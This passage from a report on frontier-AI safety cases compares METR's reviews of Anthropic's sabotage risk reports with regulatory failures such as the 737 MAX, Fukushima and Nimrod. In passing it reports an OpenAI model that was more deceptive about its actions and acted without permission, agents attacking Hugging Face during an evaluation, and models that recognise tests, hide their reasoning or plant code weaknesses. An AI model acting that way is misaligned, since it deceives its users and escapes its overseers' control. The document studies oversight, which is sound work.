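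OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because the scores come from the company's internal code.

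### Comparison with earlier models

A developer may argue that a new model is much like one already in use. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made this argument in a 2026 report on "sabotage", meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Claude Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities that the new model was very unlikely to have dangerous goals.

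METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had privately told METR what had changed between the two models. METR thought the changes were too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the new one. It wanted experimental evidence, such as earlier cases in which similar changes had made little difference.

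Even a close comparison shows only that the new model is about as safe as the old one, so someone must first establish that the old one was safe. Small differences also add up, so the tenth model in a series may be very different from the first even if each model is close to the one before.

Comparison is more useful as a reason to refuse. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor in internal tests, a decision that did not require knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The model was more deceptive about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

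### Conservative assumptions

A reviewer can assume the worst about something nobody has measured and check whether the conclusion still holds. METR did this with an older model, Claude Opus 4, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had said that the model often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR replied that somebody might get it to do hour-long software tasks reliably at great expense, for instance by running it 1,000 times and combining the answers. But METR thought even this would probably be far below the ability needed for serious sabotage, so the disagreement did not affect the conclusion.

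Relying on a conservative assumption works when the margin is wide, but it is harder with a more capable model. Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It gave the model a hidden space for its reasoning and treated the resulting score as an approximate upper limit on this ability. METR expected that further training could raise the score, in which case Anthropic's assumption was not conservative enough.

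Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the score but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

### Independent lines of argument

AI developers can also offer several lines of argument, as ONR expects nuclear operators to do. In their 2025 report for Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. The report relied on three main claims about Opus 4:

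- It was unreliable at long, complex tasks.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one conversation to the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong and that sabotage is possible only if all three are wrong. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If one mistake would make all three wrong, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

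METR found that two of the claims were connected, so that any doubt about hidden reasoning in Opus 4 was also a doubt about the model's goals. Much of the evidence that the model had no dangerous goals came from tests of its behaviour, and such tests prove little if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves well because of it. Anthropic thought it could largely rule this out because signs of it would appear in the model's written reasoning. METR answered that a model might learn to recognise a test without writing anything about it.

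METR still accepted the overall conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that weakens as models improve. In 2026, one of METR's two major objections to the Opus 4.6 report was that it gave very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its employees, and METR did not think the survey would reliably detect worrying new capabilities.

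### A recorded search for reasons the argument could fail

Safety engineers call a reason that would defeat an argument a "defeater". To find defeaters, Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether the writers of a safety case left out awkward facts, smoothed over experts' dissent, or had to narrow the definition of the system to make the argument work. They also suggest that decision-makers imagine learning six months later that their decision was unsafe, and write down what they had misjudged.

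The decision-maker would also keep a list of what they do not understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. For example, they may not know how a test works internally, which is acceptable if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on something they do not understand, they must learn it, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or treat their lack of understanding as a reason not to decide.

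Such a record lets a later reader see which doubts people considered and why they dismissed them, but it cannot show that they thought of everything. In their own trial, the researchers note that any evaluation may be inadequate if "our collective imagination has failed to specify the potential failure modes".

### What happened when outsiders reviewed real arguments

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports give a fairly detailed picture of how these substitutes work in practice.

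Anthropic wrote the 2025 report as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use. Anthropic asked METR for public comments, not for permission. METR read the full text, including passages Anthropic removed from the public version. It also read an internal review and samples of test data, and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on.

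One of Anthropic's answers on the checklist turned out to be doubtful. If a developer rewards or penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text. Anthropic first said it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them, but had been able to interview only one by the time it published. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing effort behind its models had grown.

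An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points by then. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the two models was low. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

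For the 2026 review, METR again read an unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Besides its objection about Opus 4.6's capabilities, METR had a major disagreement about the evidence for the model's good behaviour. It thought the model might have recognised some tests as tests, and it pointed to low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It marked itself "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals its developer did not intend) from such an assessment.

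METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". In its published summary, METR (2026) says that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to consider this, but an official deciding whether to allow a release would not have that evidence. It is also much better evidence against sudden harm than against slow harm. In one of the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report, a model hides weaknesses in computer code for a later model to exploit, and a few weeks without a major incident are little evidence against that.

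METR gave no probability in either review. It classed an objection as "critical" if it would make METR significantly disagree with a report's main conclusion, and found none in either report. This is a sensible way to reach a verdict without a number, because the reviewer has to say which problems would change the verdict. ONR inspectors give similar ratings, but a red rating from ONR can keep a reactor shut.

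METR also dropped or downgraded some objections after receiving private information, so the public has to trust METR on those points. For example, Anthropic used an automated scan to check whether training tasks might encourage a model to seek power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic staff did a basic check of those tasks, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

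In May 2026, METR (2026) published a similar review of the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report. It again produced two versions because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

Barrett led an outside review of a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models were unable to scheme. In a later paper, Barrett and colleagues explored how a robotics company might use that case as one component of its own safety case. They concluded that customers would benefit from such component cases but that frontier developers do not currently make them available.

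In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
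- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports and state in them what it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These terms let Apollo inspect and publish, but not stop a release. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of an earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

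### OpenAI's proposal for training

Developers usually make a safety argument just before releasing a model, but a model can cause harm earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines on what a safety argument for training should cover. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the later use of a model.

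To keep a model from learning bad behaviour, the developer would review its training data with AI tools and people, and penalise attempts to cheat on training tasks. The developer would withhold the model's step-by-step reasoning from the grading software, so that training would not teach the model to disguise that reasoning. The developer would also track whether the model recognises tests, and set limits on this recognition that would block further progress once reached.

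To contain the model, the developer would repeatedly use partly trained versions of its latest models to attack its isolated training environment, and fix any gaps this revealed. A live monitoring system would alert a person on call and automatically pause a dangerous run. The developer would store records of what the model did in a form nobody could alter.

An outside inspector could check several of these measures directly, such as whether the records are tamper-proof or whether the grading software can read the model's reasoning. Deciding whether the measures together are enough takes judgement, which the guidelines assign to OpenAI's research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist. The process also includes recording dissent and imagining how the run might go wrong. Mowshowitz would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff. He considers the list good but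 does not think that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it had begun to use them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to employee use, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

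OpenAI's staff therefore both write the safety argument and decide whether it is good enough. OpenAI has also proposed international technical standards for frontier AI, but says they are not meant to be a system of licensing, compulsory checks before release or model approval (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*, 2026).

### Whether a weak safety case is worth having

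Some safety engineers doubt that documents like these should be called safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in nuclear power and aviation. That comparison doesn't support safety cases for AI if the researchers leave out the methods that make them useful in those industries. Feakins and colleagues see safety work during development as the main omission. Without it, a safety case may become "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision somebody has already made.

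They also object to splitting the argument into parts, such as a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They criticise a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a more capable and less transparent model probably needs a more careful organisation around it.

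Barrett and colleagues worry that a well-made safety case is no longer good evidence that its writers understood the system, because AI tools can now produce a coherent document without anybody having that understanding. A reviewer may therefore need to question the people responsible as well as read what they submit.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He called for safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

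The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the weaknesses of safety cases are a reason for developers to concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

A more modest defence starts from Buhl and colleagues' view that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. A written explanation may be weak, but other people can examine and reject it, which they cannot do with a private opinion. METR's work gives this defence some support. Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained its models because METR questioned a specific answer. METR could also object that Anthropic had made a claim about "complex" tasks without saying how complex they had to be.

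A reviewer can reject an argument more easily if the developer has said what would prove it wrong. METR complained in 2025 that Anthropic should have said which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. In 2026 it noted that Anthropic had not given even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would suggest dangerous goals. If a developer doesn't specify this, it can treat each bad result as a minor exception, and the reviewer has no agreed threshold for rejecting the argument.

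## Do different inspectors reach the same decision?

Without an agreed threshold for rejecting a safety argument, two inspectors may use different ones. Suppose they separately read the safety case for the reactor with two cooling pumps, and one would let it restart while the other would keep it shut. Both decisions may be lawful, but whether the operator can restart the reactor then depends on which inspector got the file.

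An inspector can also be inconsistent over time, refusing a case in March that they would have accepted in January. And a whole agency can be consistent but wrong, perhaps because it trained all its inspectors to overlook the same hazard. Researchers can detect disagreement without knowing the right answer, by giving two inspectors the same case. To show that an agency is wrong, they need something to check its decisions against, such as accident records or a higher court's rulings.

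### Restaurant inspections in King County

Some of the best evidence that inspectors disagree comes from restaurant inspections. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial with the health department of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The trial randomly assigned half of the food safety inspectors to a peer review programme. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. Each pair took turns leading the inspection, scored health code violations separately, and then discussed their differences.

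The pairs disagreed about 60% of the time, although both inspectors saw the same kitchen at the same moment. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) adds that inspectors cited major items of the code differently even when they agreed about the food risks. (Elias managed the county's food programme.) In one restaurant, two inspectors watched staff prepare Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation.

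The 60% figure is a share of inspections, not of individual judgements. An inspector makes many judgements in one visit, so two inspectors who usually agree can still differ on at least one. If each visit involved 25 judgements, for example, a pair that disagreed on just under 4% of them would still disagree at least once in about 60% of visits. A safety case also rests on many judgements, and a disagreement about one of them may or may not change the decision.

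### Strict and lenient officials

Agencies rarely send two inspectors to score the same premises, so most researchers compare officials' averages. If an agency assigns cases at random, each official should see roughly the same mix over time, and a large difference between their averages probably comes from the officials. Ho cites a 2009 audit of New York City, which assigned restaurants to inspectors this way. Some inspectors gave an average of 15 violation points and others 50, and 28 points meant failure. Partly because of these differences, a restaurant's score at one routine inspection barely predicted its score at the next.

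Officials also differ in their decisions when the stakes are higher. Among New York immigration judges who had each heard more than 100 asylum cases, one granted asylum in 6% of cases and another in 91%, although the office assigned cases without regard to their merits. American patent examiners, who decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious, also differ considerably in how often they grant patents.

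Ho's most relevant example is a study of 40 nuclear inspectors, whose individual rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%. But finding violations is a different task from deciding whether a safety argument is good enough, and an inspector might be poor at one and good at the other.

### The same inspector after a bad visit

An inspector's strictness also changes from one visit to the next. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a different establishment with poor or worsening compliance. They consider the pattern consistent with negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to bad news than to good.

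Suspicion is sometimes reasonable, as when an ONR inspector finds one weakness in a safety case and looks for others in it. But the inspectors Ibanez and Toffel studied carried their suspicion over to a different business. For frontier AI this might be partly justified, because developers use similar training methods and a flaw in one company's tests may well exist in another's. The reviewer should then say in the assessment that the doubt began with another company's model, because otherwise the second company can't answer it.

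### Reviewers of safety arguments

There is much less evidence about people who review safety arguments. The two studies described here are small, and neither was designed to measure how often reviewers agree.

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in three real safety cases. One supported a European plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically. Another claimed that a Swiss clay formation could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The third, a preliminary case, covered European airspace as a whole. Two of the researchers read each case separately and marked every passage where they thought the reasoning was faulty, then met and agreed on a final list.

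| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Marked by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing of aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste in clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies on the final lists had been marked by both reviewers. This exaggerates their disagreement in one respect, because the aircraft spacing case used the same faulty inference 15 times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few while reviewer B marked every instance. But counting the repeated inference only once makes the agreement in that case look worse, because it is the only one of the 15 distinct problems that both reviewers found.

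Some of the errors were fairly plain. The aircraft spacing case included a claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of the four statements offered in support were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. The argument in the whole-airspace case covered each region separately and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region. Both reviewers caught this omission, which is somewhat reassuring because it could matter a great deal to safety. They agreed less about language. In the aircraft spacing case, each reviewer found two ambiguous or misleading passages, with no overlap between them.

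Greenwell and colleagues suggest that reviewer A found more kinds of fallacies because he had more experience with logic. Neither reviewer needed expert knowledge of aviation or geology, because they were checking the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. Specialists might agree more often about the flaws that matter, but they might also miss a gap in the argument because they can fill it from their own knowledge. Researchers could test this by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many each reviewer finds, which would also show which of those flaws all the reviewers miss.

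Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts to judge how often a safety function would fail when needed. The experts heard a presentation, asked individually for more information, saw everything the others had been given, and then discussed their judgements. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail no more than once in 100 demands. Twelve people judging one system is weak evidence of how often experts disagree, but it shows that experienced assessors can reach very different conclusions from the same material.

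The paper also helps explain how a small difference in confidence can produce a different decision. Suppose a reviewer believes that a system's probability of failure is below *y*, but thinks there is a probability *x* that this belief is wrong. In the worst case, the system fails with probability *y* if the reviewer is right and always fails if the reviewer is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most

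(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

Two reviewers might both believe that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000, but one is 99.9% sure and the other is 99% sure. The worst-case probability of failure is then about 2 in 1,000 for the first reviewer and about 11 in 1,000 for the second. If the regulator accepts anything below 10 in 1,000, the first reviewer accepts the system and the second rejects it. They read the evidence the same way and differ only in how much they trust it, and few people could reliably say whether they were 99% or 99.9% sure.

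Later experience can sometimes show which experts were right. *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk of Loss Prediction* (Brito and Chang, 2018) grouped experts into optimists and pessimists about the chance of losing a robot submarine, and compared their judgements with data collected afterwards. The comparison was possible because operators send such vehicles on many missions and sometimes lose one. There is no such record for catastrophic AI risk, so an optimist and a pessimist could disagree for years without either having to change their mind.

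### From kitchens to frontier AI

Applying the 60% figure to reviews of frontier AI would be a mistake. A food inspector usually works alone and scores a kitchen in one visit, while a reviewer of a safety case may have weeks to read, colleagues to consult and a company that answers written questions. The extra time and consultation should reduce the disagreement caused by haste or working alone.

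The other causes are harder to remove. In an article about the King County trial, Ho and Elias write that inspectors differed over how large a risk was, what the health code meant, and how to apply it to a particular kitchen. The model food code the inspectors worked from runs to nearly 800 pages. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm leaves a reviewer of frontier AI much more room for interpretation than a food safety rule about raw eggs leaves an inspector.

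Ho and Elias report that the King County inspectors agreed most often about violations more directly linked to food poisoning. This is a reason to expect more disagreement about frontier AI, where the link between a test result and a catastrophe is poorly understood. Two reviewers may agree that a model recognised in 5% of conversations that it was being tested, but disagree about whether this matters.

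Unusually strict reviewers are also hard to identify when there are few cases. An agency can identify a strict food inspector by averaging the results of hundreds of visits, but a reviewer of frontier AI might assess only a few models a year, all from a handful of companies. If that reviewer rejects three of them, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer is strict or the arguments were weak.

A small agency might avoid disagreement by giving every case to the same team. Developers would get similar treatment, but if the team misunderstood a kind of test, it would make the same mistake in every case. Two teams working separately would disagree more often, and their disagreements could help the agency discover the mistake.

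### What joint inspections changed

The King County trial also tested joint inspection as a remedy. At weekly meetings, the peer review group discussed the parts of the code that caused the most disagreement, and the department developed guidance and training on them. Ho then compared the two halves of the staff using more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to cite 17% to 19% more violations.

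Most of this increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so differences between inspectors narrowed, though they remained substantial. Random assignment makes it likely that peer review caused the change, but some of the new citations may have been incorrect. The county now requires all food inspectors to take part in peer review every month or every two months.

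A regulator of safety cases could copy this by having two inspectors assess the same part of a case and write down their conclusions before discussing it. If they talk first, the more senior or confident inspector may persuade the other, and the agency never learns that they disagreed. For the reactor, both might examine the claim that either pump can cool the core alone. If one accepted a calculation that the other rejected, the agency could work out whether they disagreed about the physics or about how much proof to demand. It could then issue guidance for similar claims.

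Calibration works less well when no one knows the correct answer. A trainer can show food inspectors a photograph of a dirty meat slicer and explain why it is a violation. To train reviewers of frontier AI, an agency might use past safety cases with known mistakes, such as Anthropic's first answer to METR about training on a model's written reasoning. This would help reviewers learn to ask about those mistakes, but it may not prepare them for new ones.

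King County also adjusted its restaurant ratings for the differences between inspectors that peer review had not removed. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* describes a method that combines several inspections and compares each restaurant with others in the same inspector's area, so that restaurants do not all get poor ratings because their inspector is strict. This works for 11,000 food businesses because each inspector visits many of them. However, the method also conceals real differences between areas, and a safety regulator could not accept a dangerous reactor just because others nearby were worse.

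### Enforcement models and outside experts

HSE and ONR try to make enforcement more consistent by giving inspectors a common procedure, called an enforcement management model. The inspector estimates the gap between the actual risk and the risk that would remain if the company complied with the law. The inspector then uses the model to translate this gap into a starting point for action, such as advice, a formal notice or prosecution, before considering strategic factors and factors specific to the company.

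This should help with one of the problems in King County, where inspectors often agreed about a risk but responded to it differently. It helps less when inspectors estimate the gap differently. Estimating the gap is most of the difficulty for frontier AI, because there is little relevant good practice to measure against. A table that converts the estimate into a response cannot make the estimate more accurate.

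An agency may also bring in outside experts. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tested this with American patent examiners, who assess new technology. Examiners who received comments from outside experts searched more, cited more scientific literature and granted fewer applications at the first decision. But the effects were much weaker, and the costs much higher, than earlier work had suggested. Outside experts might likewise point out evidence that a frontier AI regulator had missed, but the experiment does not show that they would make its reviewers agree with one another.

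In a broader review, *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, Ho and Sherman (2017) compared ways to make officials' decisions better and more consistent. Methods used during the work, such as peer review and monitoring by supervisors, seemed to work better than audits and appeals afterwards, but this ranking is tentative because they found few rigorous studies. Evidence about how experts judge new work is also limited. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) says that researchers have done little to test what causes the results of scientific peer review, even though journals and funding agencies depend on it.

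### Second readers and easy scores

Having a second person check decisions failed as a safeguard at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes about veterans' benefits. From 2003 to 2016, the Board randomly sent between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft decisions to a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could then correct it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases to see whether this worked.

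The review made no detectable difference. Veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions at about the same rate, and both kinds came back to the Board for further work equally often, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from Stanford's SIEPR. The Board chose the drafts for review at random, so the result was not due to the attorneys receiving harder cases.

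The Board told Congress that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. It based this figure on the same attorneys' reviews, using a definition of error that was very lenient toward judges. When the attorneys found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed further, the case was still sent back nearly three-quarters of the time. The attorneys' approval was therefore a poor guide to whether a decision would survive an appeal. Veterans do not appeal at random, so this rate does not mean that three-quarters of all decisions were wrong.

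The Board's accuracy figure could affect its funding, which gave it a reason to keep its definition narrow. David Ames, who had run the review office and helped write the study, said the office's attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found that the Board still had not fully assessed why its common errors happened.

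Inspectors can also err in the same direction. After King County began displaying restaurant ratings to the public, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations. But independent inspectors, whom the county sent to observe kitchens without reporting to the owners, found no appreciable improvement in food handling. The county's own inspectors had apparently become more lenient once their scores had public consequences. If they had all become equally lenient, comparing them with each other would not have revealed it.

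Agreement is a risky target for a regulator. Ho and Sherman warn that measuring and paying officials by results can make them trade quality for quantity. An agency can also make its reviewers agree by asking them easier questions. Two reviewers of a frontier AI safety case will nearly always agree about whether the developer ran a listed test or kept its records, but less often about whether the test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability. A review team judged by its rate of agreement could improve its score by no longer asking how hard the test was.

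## How does a regulator come to accept weak arguments?

A review team may stop asking its hardest questions because its members disagree about the answers. It may also stop because the company dislikes the questions, or because a minister wants the project to start. This is regulatory capture, which can happen without a bribe or an improper order.

Capture and poor assessment can lead a regulator to accept the same weak argument, but they need different remedies. A regulator that missed a flaw may need better staff or more time, while a captured regulator may already have excellent staff whose managers overrule them. An investigator can tell the two apart only by finding out what the officials knew and why they accepted the argument.

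### Routes to capture

Most of what a regulator knows about a plant or an AI model comes from the company. The company's engineers choose which tests to run, and they can usually explain an awkward result more fluently than an inspector can challenge it. Anyone can see when a legally required measurement is missing, but if the company only has to make a convincing argument, an inspector may never learn that it left out a test.

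Officials also move between regulators and the companies they regulate. An inspector who hopes to work for a company later can favor it just by giving it the benefit of the doubt. If the inspector let a plant run at ten times the tolerable risk, a colleague could point to the number, but a colleague who disagrees that the evidence for a safeguard is "sufficient" can only offer another opinion.

A company that chooses its own assessor can get a lenient result without influencing anybody. Two honest reviewers may differ only in how much they trust the evidence, and if the company hires the one who trusts it more, an investigator would find no misconduct.

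Ministers may want a project for the jobs, the electricity or the prestige, and they control budgets and appointments. A minister can much more easily ask an official whether another six weeks of testing is necessary than ask them to alter a measured radiation dose.

Long cooperation can also weaken an inspector's doubts. Inspectors who work with the same engineers for years usefully learn whom to trust, but they may then check less. Each year without a disaster seems to justify that trust. This is weak evidence when disasters are rare, because a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year has about a 97% chance of running for 30 years without one.

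### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, to delegate much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these "authorised representatives" acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. This is practical because the FAA could not easily employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. But the representatives answer to both the FAA and Boeing, and Boeing decides on their promotions. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

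The House of Representatives' transport committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the authorised representatives knew of the simulator result but did not tell the FAA. Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

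These failures came mostly from a lack of information. The FAA could not question a test result it had never seen, so this was poor assessment, and the decision to rely on Boeing's staff made it likely.

Other findings look more like capture. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the aircraft's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, but FAA managers sided with Boeing against them. The committee reported that managers had also overruled the agency's experts at Boeing's request on other occasions. In these cases the FAA had the information and expertise it needed, but its managers deferred to Boeing. The clearest evidence of capture is the rudder cable decision, which played no part in the crashes.

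### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and disabled most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade" and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator.

The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Staff moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an official who delayed a reactor might later work for colleagues who had wanted it running. The agency also depended on the power companies for expertise.

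The commission found that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. The regulators knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this and did not make it prepare. In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that a tsunami could reach about 15.7 metres, far above the roughly 6 metres the plant had been designed for. TEPCO put off acting on the figure, commissioned further study, and gave the regulator the calculation only four days before the disaster.

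The commission also described how the regulators told the companies they need not consider a long loss of all power, because it was unlikely, and then asked the companies to write the justification. The regulators had therefore made their decision before there was any argument to judge.

By the commission's own account, this was regulatory capture. The officials knew of the hazard and had the authority to act, but they let the companies postpone the work. Poor assessment contributed, since better experts might have insisted earlier on a higher tsunami estimate, but the regulators failed to act even on what they knew.

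### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, led the official review, which reported in 2009.

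The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed XV230. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the ministry team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, which reproduces the review's main findings. An inspector who traced one hazard to its evidence, as Dallas recommends, could have found the gap quickly. But QinetiQ supported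 the work without reading BAE Systems' reports, and the ministry team accepted it.

Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe this treat a safety case as paperwork to complete and have no reason to look for a fire hazard. He did not find that anyone had bribed QinetiQ or ordered it to approve the case. *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the same review, describes how reorganisation and savings targets had also made airworthiness a lower priority for the ministry.

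The sociologist Andrew Hopkins puts more weight on the absence of an outside regulator. In *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), he notes that a "customer acceptance conference" approved the case internally. Without independent scrutiny, he writes, a safety case "may not be worth the paper it is written on". QinetiQ was called the independent adviser, but it was working for the same ministry that wanted to keep the aircraft flying.

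Nimrod is mainly a case of poor assessment. There was no separate regulator to capture, and the people who approved the safety case do not seem to have knowingly ignored the danger. Relying on independence alone is therefore risky, because an assessor under no improper pressure can still approve a document without reading the evidence behind it.

| Case | What the assessors knew | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
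| 737 MAX, flight-control software | The FAA lacked important test results and design changes | Mostly poor assessment, caused partly by delegation |
| 737 MAX, rudder cables | FAA specialists identified the hazard; managers overruled them | Capture |
| Fukushima | Regulators knew that a tsunami could cut off all power | Capture |
| Nimrod | The adviser and the ministry did not check which hazards remained open | Mostly poor assessment |

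### Piper Alpha and the argument over North Sea safety cases

The British offshore regime began after the regulator, the Department of Energy, inspected the Piper Alpha platform and missed its faults. It inspected the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990) and mentioned persistent undermanning and inadequate guidance.

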